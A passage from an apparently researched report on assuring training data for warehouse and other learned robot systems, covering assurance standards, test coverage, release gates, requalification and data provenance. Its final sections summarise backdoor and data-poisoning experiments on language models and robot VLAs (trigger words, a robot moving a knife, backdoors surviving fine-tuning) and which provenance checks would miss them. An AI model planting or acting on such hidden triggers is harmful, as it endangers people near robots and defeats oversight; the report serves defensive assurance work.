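From there, AMLAS derives data requirements for relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. Relevance means that the data resemble what the component will meet in use. Accuracy covers measurement and labelling errors. The University of York's *2.3.1 Sufficiency of training data* distinguishes balance, which concerns the dataset by itself, from completeness, which compares the dataset with the operating domain. A dataset with equal numbers of standing and walking people is balanced, but it is incomplete if people at the site also crouch.

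For the stop sign, the images must represent what the car's camera would record and show only signs found on UK roads. Every label box must enclose the whole sign, even if a branch hides part of it. The dataset needs equal numbers of each sign in the Highway Code. It also needs examples of every viable combination of the listed conditions, of which there are at most 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728.

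An assessor can check each of these demands, and in the example the first dataset meets few of them. The photographs come from Germany, so the team removes signs that UK roads don't have. It also merges the rare wildlife warnings into one class and adds synthetic images of heavy rain because the dataset has too few real ones. The final tests use separate verification data, collected independently of the developers. These data deliberately include a disproportionate share of hard cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light.

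Some of these choices would be unsafe near a robot arm. Merging rare wildlife signs does little harm, but merging crouching, kneeling and lying people into "other postures" would balance the numbers while hiding the shortage of examples of each posture. The combined score is also doubtful, because a detector that misses many signs can score as well as one that raises many false alarms. Paterson and colleagues do require developers to show that a score of 0.90 satisfies the original requirements, but a separate limit on missed detections is simpler for an arm near people.

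Paterson and colleagues also describe uses of AMLAS in healthcare, cars and aerospace. The stop-sign case, including its curve of performance in fog, is illustrative, so it doesn't show that cars developed this way miss fewer signs.

### What road vehicles and aviation add

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also called ISO/PAS 8800, defines a separate safety life cycle for the dataset. It starts with a safety analysis of the dataset, followed by requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance. For the warehouse robot, that analysis could reveal, before anyone ran the filter for idle segments, that the filter would delete protective stops.

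Verification here means checking the dataset against its written requirements, and validation means checking that it suits the real use. A dataset could contain every posture on the developer's list and still fail validation if workers at the site lie on the floor to reach under the shelves and the list omits that posture.

ISO sets no figures for any of this. According to the document's introduction, AI has too many applications and changes too fast for detailed requirements to be possible. The document also leaves hazard analysis to other automotive standards. The carmaker therefore has to identify the hazard at the start of the chain and set the threshold at the end.

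The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach "learning assurance". Conventional development follows a V-shaped cycle, from requirements down to code and back up through tests. EASA and the company Daedalean reshaped this into a W by adding stages for data management and training, and for independent verification of both. EASA (2026) explained to Asia-Pacific regulators that these stages are needed because a learned model's behaviour cannot be separated from its data and learning process. It suggests that regulators ask applicants how they selected, labelled and protected their datasets and made them representative.

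EASA relies heavily on the operating domain, a description of the conditions in which the learned component will work, because it determines which data the developer must collect. Werner (2025), in *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations*, notes that the agency specifies properties for this description but no format or method for writing it. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) proposes defining the domain by parameters and categories of data, whereas developers of self-driving cars usually define it by scenarios. In the warehouse, a parameter might be "light at floor level between 50 and 500 lux", and a scenario might be "a worker restocks the bottom shelf during the evening shift". Parameters are easier to count, but scenarios capture events that unfold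 over time, so a robot developer probably needs both.

EASA's *MLEAP Project* (2023) found that developers usually did not address data completeness and representativeness as such, and that almost no dedicated tools existed for doing so.

None of this is binding yet. EASA has proposed detailed specifications, and comments closed in March 2026. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency had not published its responses by September. According to Unmanned Airspace, the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves generative AI for later. It also covers AI that assists or cooperates with people. A detector that stops an arm without human approval is closer to what EASA calls advanced automation, which it added to its draft guidance only in June 2026.

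### Robots whose tasks are not fixed

Paterson and colleagues limit AMLAS mainly to traditional components, such as image classifiers, and exclude generative models. There are good reasons for this limit, and most apply to a VLA.

In a VLA's training data, the label is whatever movement the operator made. Many other movements would have been acceptable, whereas a photograph of a stop sign has only one correct label. The operator's movement can also be unsafe to imitate, even if it was recorded accurately.

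The Highway Code lists road signs, but an instruction such as "tidy up this aisle" can lead to almost any handling task. Each new task may bring a hazard for which nobody has derived a data requirement.

The earlier training data are also harder to justify for a VLA. In the stop-sign example, the developers start from a network trained for an autonomous truck and record why its driving scenes are similar enough. A VLA starts from web images and pooled episodes from other robots, and no developer could make that argument in detail for each source.

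A developer can still use part of the method by separating the hazards present in every task from those specific to some tasks. An arm can strike a person whatever it is doing, so the data requirements for detecting people apply to every task. Burns, spills and falling loads depend on what the robot handles, so the developer would have to derive those requirements task by task, and the robot would have to refuse instructions for tasks that have not been approved.

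*A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (Odinokov and Yavorskiy, 2026) proposes building training data by starting from what could be harmed. An engineer first lists everything worth protecting, from a bystander's limbs to stored goods, without ranking or filtering. The engineer then lists how each item could be exposed to harm and what could cause each exposure, such as an obstacle that blocks the robot's view of a person. A simulator produces thousands of labelled variations of each scenario, with different lighting, camera angles, body poses and sensor noise, and the developer fine-tunes the model on these scenes.

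One example is a humanoid robot that puts a can on a table in a kindergarten, where a local rule requires objects to be at least 10 centimetres from the edge. A simulator varies the table, the can and the light, and labels each placement as safe or a violation. A model trained on these labels learns to find the table's edge and to override the robot's planner when a placement would break the rule.

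This starting point suits a general-purpose robot fairly well, since the things worth protecting in a warehouse change less often than the tasks. But the pipeline includes no estimate of risk, no rule for how many scenes are enough and no acceptance threshold. The kindergarten example also shows how faults in a safety requirement carry over into the data. A tall bottle 12 centimetres from the edge is labelled "safe", even if a child could knock it off by bumping the table.

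Odinokov and Yavorskiy sensibly suggest that certifiers could audit the list of hazards and the fidelity of the simulation as well as the finished model. They also suggest using the same datasets for fine-tuning and for checking compliance, but the test would then not be independent, because the model would face scenes from the simulator used to train it. They report no experiment, so nobody yet knows whether the pipeline makes robots safer.

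### The warehouse robot, from hazard to requirement

For the warehouse robot, the hazard is hitting the crouching worker, and the safety requirement is to stop the arm when any part of a person is within one metre. In the earlier calculation, the safety layer had 0.1 seconds to react, enough time for a camera running at 30 frames per second to capture three images. A car approaching a stop sign at 50 kilometres per hour takes nearly six seconds to cover the last 80 metres, enough time for the same camera to capture about 170 images.

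A per-frame requirement for the robot would be misleading because a shoulder that is too faint to detect in one image will probably be too faint in the next two. If a detector found people in 95% of frames and its misses were independent, it would miss somebody in all three frames once in 8,000 approaches. The real rate would probably be higher. The requirement should be set per approach, with a miss defined as no detection within the time allowed.

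The position error must also be much smaller than for the stop sign. The earlier example left a margin of 11 centimetres. Clock errors may account for up to 5 of those, so the detector may misplace the person by at most 6 centimetres.

The next step is to list the conditions that could make the detector fail. A first version might look like this:

| Condition | Values to cover |
|---|---|
| Posture | Standing, bending, crouching, lying |
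| Part of the body hidden | None, a third, two thirds, all but a shoulder |
| Nearest object | Shelf upright, full pallet, half-empty pallet, trolley |
| Light | Bright, normal, dim, glare |
| Clothing | Orange vest, dark, carton-coloured, bulky coat |
| Distance from the arm | 1, 1.5, 2 and 3 metres |
| Position | Ahead of the arm, left, right, behind |
| Person's movement | Still, slow, walking, sudden |
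| Arm's load | None, small carton, large carton, carton in front of the camera |
| Camera | Clean, dusty, scratched, slightly out of line |

Ten conditions with four values each give 4^10 = 1,048,576 combinations. Recording one minute of each would take a crew about two years, working around the clock. The AMLAS requirement to cover every viable combination is workable for 1,728 kinds of stop-sign photograph but impractical at this scale.

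### Covering pairs, then adding the dangerous cases

Software testers often handle this problem by covering every pair of values instead of every combination. Ten conditions with four values each form 45 pairs of conditions, and each of these has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, such as "crouching and dim" or "crouching and glare", which makes 720 pairs of values. Each scene has one value for every condition, so it covers 45 of these pairs, and covering all 720 takes at least 720 / 45 = 16 scenes. A known construction covers them in 28 scenes.

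The planner can also build the list one scene at a time, choosing each scene to include as many pairs not yet covered as possible. Before starting, the planner has to remove impossible pairs, such as lying down and walking.

Pairwise coverage does not guarantee that every combination of three values is covered. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten conditions, each with 64 combinations of values, which makes 7,680 triples. Twenty-eight scenes can cover at most 28 × 120 = 3,360 of them, or 44%. The plan could easily leave out a worker who is crouching, almost completely hidden and in dim light, and still have 100% pairwise coverage.

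The method has another weakness with learned systems. One test per combination may be enough for a conventional program, which usually responds the same way to the same settings. But a detector can find one crouching worker in dim light and miss the next, who has broader shoulders. The crew therefore has to record each of the 28 kinds of scene with different people on different days.

The developer has to add the dangerous combinations by hand, reasoning backwards from the accident. The arm hits somebody if the camera sees little of them, the image has poor contrast, the arm is heading for that spot and the person cannot get out of the way. Taking the worst value for each of these four conditions gives a scene with a worker crouching in dim light behind a half-empty pallet, with only a shoulder visible. The developer can fix those four values and vary the other six conditions pairwise, which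 takes at most 28 more scenes.

Some important cases don't fit the table. One worker may stand in front of another, so the detector finds only one person. Someone may still be within the arm's reach when it restarts after a protective stop, or may step into the aisle just after the VLA has begun a long action chunk. Warehouse staff and near-miss reports are probably better sources for such cases than the developer's imagination.

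### How many examples, and how accurate

The number of test approaches for a dangerous combination depends on how often it occurs. If it occurs f times per hour and the team allows it to cause at most r dangerous misses per hour, the rule of three requires

n = 3 · f / r

independent approaches without a miss. Suppose the whole function may fail dangerously once per million hours, and the team reserves half of that allowance for the hidden crouching worker. If the situation arises once per 10,000 hours, n is 3 × 0.0001 / 0.0000005 = 600. Recording each of the 28 scenes in 22 separate sessions would provide 616 approaches. The remaining half of the allowance has to be enough for all other situations.

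No such formula gives the number of training examples needed, so the developer can train the detector on 500, 1,000 and 2,000 examples of hidden crouching workers and check whether it still improves on separate development data. If the miss rate stops falling while it is still well above the target, more examples of the same kind won't help, and the developer may need a different camera.

The labels need a rule for hidden body parts. If labellers mark only the visible shoulder, the detector may learn to ignore a hand behind the pallet that is 30 centimetres closer to the robot's arm. The label should therefore enclose the whole body, as in the stop-sign rule. Because labellers can't see the hidden hand, the crew would have to record its position with motion sensors or a second camera.

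To pass the acceptance test for this hazard, the frozen detector must detect all 616 approaches, locate the nearest body part to within 6 centimetres, and stay below an agreed number of false alarms. The test limits false alarms because people tend to turn off a detector that keeps stopping the robot for harmless objects, such as a coat on a hook.

### A release gate for the data and the model

Yang and colleagues propose a way to combine many such requirements into one decision. They divide the operating domain into cells, each a combination of conditions, and give each cell s a weight w_s for its risk and a minimum number of independent episodes. Coverage is then

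coverage = Σ w_s · c_s / Σ w_s

where c_s is 1 if the cell has its minimum number of episodes and 0 if it doesn't. The data pass only if c_s is also 1 for every safety-critical cell. If the hidden crouching worker carries 2% of the total weight and is the only cell without enough episodes, coverage is 98% and the data still fail. In their own hypothetical example, a hospital robot must handle a crowded corridor at night with a wet floor and a wheelchair user, and 100,000 runs through empty corridors by day do not count towards that cell.

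They would base each minimum on a confidence limit. This makes sense for test data, but for training data the minimum remains a judgement that tests may later contradict.

A second gate applies to the trained model. It must meet all three of these conditions in every safety-critical cell:

lower confidence limit on task success ≥ required success rate

upper confidence limit on unsafe actions ≤ permitted rate

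99th percentile of loop time ≤ deadline

Loop time is the time from sensing to movement. The team has to use the risk analysis to set the thresholds before comparing models. The success condition prevents a robot from passing by never moving, but the team must count a run as successful if the robot stops for a person and then finishes the task.

Yang and colleagues illustrate the gate with two warehouse-picking models, each tested in 1,000 trials with people present. Model A succeeds in 94% of trials and acts unsafely in 12 trials, while model B succeeds in 91% and acts unsafely in 2. The gate permits an unsafe-action rate of 1% and a loop time of 100 milliseconds. Model A fails on both despite its higher success rate, because the upper limit on its unsafe-action rate is 1.91% and each loop takes 180 milliseconds. Model B meets both requirements, with an upper limit of 0.60% and a loop time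 of 60 milliseconds, but it still has to show sufficient success in each cell.

All these numbers are hypothetical, and Yang and colleagues do not validate the gate on a real robot. The example also understates how many trials the gate needs, because it pools trials that the rule would count separately for each cell. If the 1,000 trials came from 20 critical cells, each cell would have only 50, and even with no unsafe actions the upper limit on its unsafe rate would be 5.8%. About 300 trials per cell with no unsafe actions would meet the 1% limit, but a model with a true unsafe rate of 0.1% would have only about one chance in 400 of achieving this in all 20 cells. With 1,000 trials per cell, the rule allows up to four unsafe actions in each, and the same model would pass about 93% of the time. That requires 20,000 trials in total, so the list of critical cells has to be short.

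The timing condition covers only 99% of loops, so a loop that runs 30 times per second can miss its deadline about once every three seconds and still pass. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a 99th percentile doesn't guarantee meeting a deadline, and require either a proven time limit or an independent fallback where safety depends on it.

### When simulated scenes may count

Simulation spares people from crouching in front of a moving arm. It also solves the labelling problem, because the hidden hand's exact position is known in simulation. AMLAS lets developers use synthetic images to fill gaps in both development and verification data. Yang and colleagues would count real and simulated episodes separately, and an assessor should insist on this. Otherwise, a report could list 10 real approaches and 5,990 simulated ones simply as 6,000 approaches.

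A crude simulator may be acceptable for generating training data, because tests on real people will show whether the detector learned something useful from it. But any error in a simulator used to generate test data becomes an error in the safety claim, so the developer has to show first that the simulator is faithful to reality.

Yang and colleagues measure fidelity by the difference between the success rates in simulation and in reality,

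Δ = |p_sim − p_real|

and would report it with its uncertainty. They cite one set of tests in which simulated and real results differed substantially and another in which they agreed closely after researchers had aligned the simulator with the real system. The delays in sensors and motors need the same care as the images, because they also affect whether learned behaviour transfers to a real robot.

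A detector can have similar miss rates in simulation and reality even when the simulator is poor. Suppose a team recreates 200 real approaches in simulation, and the detector misses 10 people in the real approaches and 10 in the simulated ones. If the simulated misses are all in different scenes from the real ones, the simulator has predicted none of the real failures. The team should therefore compare the results scene by scene.

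A small number of trials also limits how precisely a simulator can be checked. If a detector succeeds in 95 of 100 real trials and 95 of 100 separate simulated trials, the true success rates could still differ by about 6 percentage points. A simulator checked this way cannot support a claim about a miss rate of one in 1,000.

A reasonable rule would count a simulated test scene only if its conditions fall between those where the team has shown that simulation agrees with reality. For example, if the two agree at 50 and 500 lux, a simulated scene at 200 lux could count towards coverage, but one at 10 lux could not. The same applies to body shapes, clothing and camera faults. For a safety-critical combination such as the hidden crouching worker, the final count should include only real approaches, with actors and an arm that cannot reach them. Simulation can still help the team choose scenes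 by finding those where the detector is most likely to fail.

### When an earlier qualification lapses

A qualification lapses when a change affects something its evidence relied on, until somebody shows that the evidence still applies or replaces it. Work that the change doesn't affect need not be repeated. For example, if the robot moves to another city, correct labels remain correct, but the argument that the images represent the site no longer holds.

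| Change | What usually still holds | What somebody must show again |
|---|---|---|
| New robot body | Origin of the data, accuracy of labels | That camera views, reach, speed and stopping distance match those in the data; all tests of the complete robot |
| New site | The same, plus tests of conditions that both sites share | That the list of conditions is complete; how often people come near; tests of new conditions |
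| Fine-tuning of the VLA | Evidence about the older data and the unchanged detector | Quality of the new episodes; all tests of the VLA's behaviour |
| Retraining of the detector | Evidence about the older data | Quality of the new data; all detector tests, from zero |
| New camera or firmware | Accuracy of the old labels | That old images resemble new ones; timing and detection tests |

Fine-tuning requires new tests even if it uses only an hour of data, because it can change the network's behaviour in situations that the new data don't include. A VLA that learns to handle a new type of carton might also keep less distance from people. The developer can't rule that out by inspecting the new episodes.

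A new robot body can invalidate detector data even if the data contain no robot movements. A half-empty pallet hides much more of a worker from a camera 80 centimetres above the floor than from one at 150 centimetres. Paterson and colleagues accept images from a different camera if its performance is comparable and its resolution identical. This is a sensible minimum, but the camera's height and angle also matter.

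Yang and colleagues say that changing any safety-relevant component creates a new system that needs assessment. Their triggers for assessment include changes to the model, sensors, firmware, calibration, gripper, human supervision and operating domain, as well as incidents and measurable drift in performance. They imagine a camera update that leaves task success at 96% but raises loop time from 72 to 128 milliseconds. In the warehouse, where the worker and the arm approach each other at 2.6 metres per second, they would move almost 15 centimetres closer in the additional 56 milliseconds, exceeding the safety layer's 11-centimetre margin.

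Wear can have the same effect without any update. In another of their calculations, weaker brakes, slower reactions and less certain sensing increase the required distance from a person from 1.90 to 2.86 metres. The detector must then recognise people almost a metre further away, and a dataset that was complete for the old distance may contain too few examples at the new one.

The site can also change while the robot stays the same. To detect this, Yang and colleagues calculate the total variation distance between how often each cell occurs now and how often it occurred at release, which is easy for a short list of cells. In their example, one difficult cell grows from 5% to 20% of the work and the distance is 0.20. Overall success falls from 96.2% to about 94.3%, although the robot performs exactly as before within each cell. If a new cell appears that nobody has data for, the operator has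 to decide whether the robot should keep working there.

For planned updates, Yang and colleagues recommend first running the new version without control of the motors, then on a few robots or in a restricted area. The team compares it with the old version in every cell and goes back to the old one if the new one misses a preset threshold. ISO/PAS 8800 also provides for retraining, revalidation and reapproval before redeployment. At two minutes per approach, repeating the 616 tests for the hidden crouching worker would take about 20 hours, and the other critical combinations would need tests too. A warehouse that wants to use new episodes for training every month therefore has good reason to keep the detector frozen and fine-tune only the VLA.

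## Recording and verifying where training data came from

Deciding which tests to repeat after a change requires knowing which data each version of a model learned from. Developers can track the episodes they record themselves with cheap methods, most of them decades old, but they usually have no record of the web data used to train the vision-language model that most robot models start from.

### At the moment of recording

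A record of origin is strongest when it begins in the recording device. A robot or handheld gripper can store a secret key in a protected chip and sign each episode as it writes the file. Anyone with the matching public key can check which device produced the file. C2PA is an industry coalition that develops signed labels, called Content Credentials, for photographs and video. Its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* recommends signatures that can be traced back to the sensor for data fed to a deployed model, and the same method works for training data.

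A device signature does not show that the scene was real, since somebody could hold a photograph in front of the lens. It also does not show that the camera was pointing in the direction recorded in the file. For that, the crew needs a calibration log of camera positions, joint offsets and clocks. Liu and colleagues include such records in their proposed dataset passport.

The log is most useful when something goes wrong. Suppose a camera slips by one degree on a Tuesday afternoon. If the crew calibrates every morning and logs the results, the assessor can set aside just Tuesday's episodes, perhaps 150 of them. Without a log, the assessor has to treat every episode from that camera as suspect.

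The device should also number its episodes and sign each number along with the episode's data. Otherwise a crew could delete ten near-misses before handing over the dataset, and every remaining file would still pass its signature check.

### One altered episode

A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file. The common SHA-256 method turns a file of any size into a number of 256 binary digits. Changing a single pixel in an image produces a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same number. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and American, Australian, New Zealand and British partners, recommends using hashes to detect changes to training data in storage or transit.

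A large dataset needs one code for the whole collection. A hash tree produces it by combining the episodes' hashes in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, until a single top-level hash remains. A toy version with three-digit codes shows how this works. To combine codes a and b, take the last three digits of

31·a + 17·b

Suppose four episodes have the codes 412, 087, 655 and 230. If somebody cuts a protective stop out of the third episode, its code changes from 655 to 121.

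| | Original dataset | After the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Episode codes | 412, 087, 655, 230 | 412, 087, 121, 230 |
| Episodes 1 and 2 combined | 251 | 251 |
| Episodes 3 and 4 combined | 215 | 661 |
| Top-level code | 436 | 018 |

An assessor who wrote down 436 last month knows at once that the dataset has changed. By comparing the lower rows, the assessor can also find the altered episode without checking the other half of the tree. (A three-digit code would be useless in practice, because a forger could try edits until one happened to give 436 again.)

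The tree also lets an assessor check one episode without the rest. For episode 3, the supplier sends the file and two codes, 230 and 251. The assessor calculates 655 from the file, combines it with 230 to get 215, and combines 251 with 215 to get 436. For a dataset of a million episodes, the supplier would send only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, along with the file. This is useful when the raw recordings fill several petabytes. If the supplier publishes the top-level hash first and the assessor then picks episodes at random, the supplier can't clean up the chosen ones in time.

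Harmless changes also give a file a new hash. If somebody compresses a video without visibly changing it, the assessor can't tell from the hashes alone whether they compressed the file or removed a crouching worker from it. Comparing hashes finds exact copies shared by the training and test sets but misses near-copies, which are much more common. For example, two frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart have unrelated hashes.

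### What a signature adds

A hash helps only if the assessor knows the correct value. The developer therefore puts the top-level hash in a manifest, a list of the dataset's contents and their origin, and signs the manifest with a private key. C2PA (2025) uses X.509 certificates, the kind websites use, to link a key to an organisation's name. The assessor still has to decide whose certificates to accept, so C2PA's *Content Credentials* ties trust in a record to a defined trust model.

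A valid signature proves that whoever held the key signed this manifest and that nobody has changed the listed data since, but not that the recordings are accurate, safe to imitate or representative. The signature is still valid if the timestamps are wrong because the camera's clock ran 100 milliseconds late, or if no episode contains a crouching worker. If somebody stole the key, a valid signature no longer shows that the key's owner signed the manifest.

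The NSA recommends digitally signing the original data and having whoever makes a later revision sign it. It also recommends signature methods that would resist a quantum computer. This makes sense for robots because a robot may work for fifteen years, and an accident investigator may need the records after that. The NSA also advises checking the database's certificate at the start of each training run and aborting if the check fails.

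Assessors should also check details such as the hash algorithm. One sample in C2PA's guidance uses SHA-1 for a model file's hash, although researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash in 2017. The sample is only an illustration, but a developer could easily copy it.

### Datasheets and Content Credentials

In a datasheet, a dataset's makers answer standard questions about why they collected the data, what it contains, how they labelled it and what it should not be used for. A data card is a shorter, more structured version. Both are written for people, and the warehouse operator might learn from a good one that all the workers in the recordings were standing, which no signature can show. But anyone can write a datasheet, and nothing in it ties the description to particular files, so a supplier could replace half the episodes without changing the text.

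Content Credentials were designed mainly for media that people look at. C2PA (2026) released version 2.3 of the specification in January. A photograph can carry its manifest inside the file, but most machine learning datasets can't, so C2PA suggests putting the manifest in a separate file next to the data. The manifest can list thousands of files with their hashes, and a model's manifest can name its training data as an "ingredient".

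The developer can also sign the training, test and evaluation sets separately. C2PA recommends this because somebody could corrupt a model by changing how the data are divided or the order used in training. The greater benefit for a safety case is that nobody can remove the hardest scenes from a test set signed before training without the change being detectable. But the signature doesn't show that the developers never looked at the test set.

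The signature ensures that everyone analyses the same files, but the assessor needs observations from the warehouse to know whether the files resemble it. C2PA therefore goes too far in claiming that statistical analysis of the signed sets could prove that they are "representative of the real world".

The two approaches work best together. If the datasheet is one of the files in the signed manifest, the supplier can't later deny having claimed that the data included 600 crouching workers. The claim may still be false, but an assessor has a fixed statement to check and knows which organisation made it.

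### From raw episodes to the model's weights

Between recording and training, developers crop images, remove idle segments, add captions and reject failed attempts. The NSA recommends storing every lasting change as a new entry with a description, rather than overwriting the earlier entry. An assessor could then check what each filter removed.

*RoboLineage* (2026) describes an open-source system that keeps such a history for robots. It records the reason for accepting or rejecting each episode and any later human decision to overrule the software. Before training, it freezes the selected episodes in a "dataset lock" protected by hashes. After training, it links the trained weights (the numbers that determine the network's behaviour) to that lock, the version of the training code and the earlier model the developer started from.

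Recording the data's history takes little storage. Across 500 recorded attempts, the raw data averaged 72.6 mebibytes per attempt and the history 68 kibibytes, or 0.09% as much. At that rate, the history of a dataset with 76,000 episodes, the size of DROID, would take up about 5 gigabytes, so storage is not a good reason to leave it out.

With this chain, a developer who discovers the slipped camera can list every model trained on Tuesday's episodes and every robot that runs one of those models. Without it, the developer would have to either recall the whole fleet or leave robots in service without knowing which ones are affected.

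But a complete history can contain bad decisions. In *RoboLineage*, language-model agents review the episodes, and they admitted 4 of the 194 (2.1%) that experts had rejected. The system would have hashed and locked those four just like the others. The tests covered only three combinations of robot and learning method, and they did not separate the benefit of the record-keeping from that of the automated review.

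Two other projects record what happens outside training. *Traceable World State* (2026) logs what a robot's software recorded about its surroundings and why, in a form that exposes tampering and allows exact replay. The prototype passed its 38 software tests, but it is independent of any particular robot hardware and is closer to a tool for experiments than to a flight recorder. *Replicable Simulation-Based Robot Validation through Provenance* (2026) links simulated test data to the models and steps that produced it. According to the paper, no earlier study was known to have modelled provenance for robot data, which suggests that this work is at an early stage.

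### Proving that the stated data produced the model

The developer's word is still the only evidence of which dataset produced the weights. A developer could also train on undeclared episodes, then attach the approved dataset's hash to the resulting weights. Hashes can't reveal this, because nobody can calculate a network's weights from its data without repeating the training.

Examining the finished model doesn't reliably show what data it was trained on either. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cites arguments that statistical tests can neither reliably confirm nor refute that a particular record was in the training data, and concludes that trainers should commit to their data before training. *OVIG* (2026) adds that checks on a model's final behaviour may miss departures from the agreed training procedure.

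The strongest alternative is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its inputs. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes one such design, ZkAudit, in which the supplier commits to a dataset and a set of weights, then proves that training on the dataset produced the weights. An auditor can later ask questions about both. In principle, a robot maker could learn how many episodes contain crouching people without seeing the recordings. *ZKPROV* (2025) proves only that a model is tied to a dataset that some authority has approved, not how the model was trained.

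Speed is the main obstacle. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) quote just under a second per training step for a network with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to size, a VLA with 3 billion parameters would need up to five minutes per step, or almost a year for 100,000 steps.

Liu and Sharma propose a cheaper method that combines records with spot checks. At every step, the training program records a hash of the data it used and compact fingerprints of the network before and after. It adds each record to a signed chain, so nobody can change an old entry unnoticed. A checking program then picks a small share of the steps at random, repeats them with the declared data and compares the results. If a trainer used undeclared data in k steps and the checker repeats each step with probability p, the chance of catching at least one is

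1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 1%, the chance of detection is about 10% with ten false steps and 95% with 300. Undeclared data usually affect many steps. If 3 of 323 episodes are undeclared and each step uses 64 randomly chosen moments, almost half of all steps include data from those episodes. In a run of 40,000 steps, the trainer would have no realistic chance of escaping detection.

In tests on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, the method increased training time by at most 19% for the largest model and memory use by at most 11%. This overhead is low enough for ordinary use. Detection rates closely matched the theory, and an attempt to alter a finished model without disturbing its fingerprint failed.

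The practical version's guarantees depend on a disguised program that runs on the trainer's own computer, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't forge or modify it. That assumption is an engineering judgement, not a mathematical result, and a well-funded company might defeat the protection. Nobody appears to have tried the method on a robot model, although it should work for any training step that a computer can repeat exactly. The checker also needs the network's complete starting state. For a VLA, that state is usually a vision-language model from another company, so the certificate covers only the training done after that company's work.

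Even a perfect proof shows only which data the developer used, so a dataset with no crouching workers would get the same certificate as one that includes them.

### Experiments with corrupted data

Researchers who deliberately corrupted training data found that a small number of corrupted examples can give a model a hidden behaviour that appears only when a certain cue is present.

In the largest study, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 corrupted documents into the training data to make the models write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those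 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

This result counts against relying on a large amount of clean data to dilute a few bad files. Before the study, a developer could reasonably have hoped this would work, and the NSA had recommended adding clean data to outnumber corrupted samples. In a related experiment, further training on clean data did weaken a hidden behaviour, but slowly. Anthropic, which took part in the study, cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for behaviours more complex than producing gibberish.

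In *!Imperio, smolVLA*, Bühler and Schutera (2026) tested a small VLA on a real robot arm that had to place a toy brick on a square. They trained one model on 320 clean episodes, a second with one corrupted episode added, and a third with three. Each model made 120 attempts, 90 of them with a nonsense word in the instruction. With three corrupted episodes, the word stopped the robot from completing the task in all 90 attempts, and the arm moved to a fixed position instead. With one, the robot completed the task in 6.7% of the attempts with the word.

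The clean model is the right comparison, and its success rate also fell, from about 50% to 27.8%, when the instruction contained the strange word. The single corrupted episode therefore accounts for the drop from 27.8% to 6.7%, which is still large. Bühler and Schutera also report that corruption did not affect success on normal instructions, which was about 50% for all three models. But with only 30 such attempts per model, they could easily have missed a change of ten percentage points. They trained each version once, on one task, so nobody knows how much the result would vary between training runs.

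*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) replaced 5 of 500 simulated demonstrations and made a larger VLA carry out a different movement when the cue was present. The five replacements were complete, working recordings whose images matched their movements, so they would have passed the usual checks on file quality.

These hidden behaviours could hurt someone. In a demonstration in *TMT* (2026), a robot told to put a carrot in a pot normally did so, but when a particular vegetable was also on the table, it picked up a knife and moved it towards the middle of the workspace.

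Whether a provenance check would have caught the corruption depends on when it entered the data.

| Corrupted material | Check that would catch it | When the check would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Web documents, as in the study by Souly and colleagues | Hashes, if a trusted party had reviewed and signed the original pages | On the open web, where there is usually no trusted original |
| Episodes added to a robot dataset, as in the tests by Bühler and Schutera | The signed manifest, if it predates the addition; device signatures, because the added episodes were edited copies | If the contributor signs the dataset and nobody requires device signatures |
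| Replaced demonstrations, as in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* | The top-level hash, if the replacement came after signing | If the contributor recorded the demonstrations on an approved device |
| Data that a trainer adds in secret | Repeating random training steps | If the trainer declares the bad data openly |

An outsider who tampers with a finished dataset will almost certainly be caught, but a trusted contributor who records bad episodes will not, though signatures at least identify everything else that person supplied. Watching a sample of episodes doesn't help much, because a reviewer who picks 300 at random from a million has about one chance in 670 of seeing any of five corrupted ones. Bühler and Schutera estimate that 1% of a community collection with 22,900 episodes would be about 230, but nobody has shown whether an attack on a collection of that size needs 230 corrupted episodes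 or still only three.

Honest mistakes might have a similar effect. In these experiments, a few episodes determined what the model did in a rare situation because they all showed the same response to it. If a warehouse dataset has only five episodes with a crouching worker, and the operator kept the arm moving in all five, a VLA might learn to do the same, and checking signatures or hashes would not detect the problem.

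### The vision-language model underneath

All these methods work only if someone has the data and is willing to record it. For most VLAs, that is true only of the later training. Xiaomi's team, for example, could in principle sign every hour of its gripper recordings, but it started from Qwen3-VL, which another company had trained. A robot maker can hash that model's weights to prove which version it used, but the hash doesn't show which images and text the model learned from, and suppliers of such models don't fully disclose them.

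Even a supplier willing to document where its data came from would have trouble doing so. The NSA notes that data crawled from the web have no trusted curator and no original version to hash. Some image collections are only lists of links, and the content behind a link can change after the list is published. The NSA estimates that corrupting enough of one such collection to be useful to an attacker could cost as little as $60. According to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), data at this scale are the hardest to vet, and repairing a poisoned model may require retraining it from scratch.

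Fine-tuning on clean robot data does not reliably remove what a model learned earlier. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) put a hidden behaviour into a base VLA and then fine-tuned the model on clean data, as a customer would. The behaviour still appeared in 79.8% of tests on real-world tasks and 95.3% on a simulated benchmark. The model's success rate on normal tasks was 95.0%, compared with 96.4% for an untouched model, so a customer would have had little reason to suspect it. Behaviour planted with an earlier technique survived in only about a third of cases, which suggests that persistence depends heavily on how the behaviour got into the model. The experiment altered a robot model, but the same concern applies to the vision-language model it is built from.

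A robot maker has three ways to deal with this, and each has a price.

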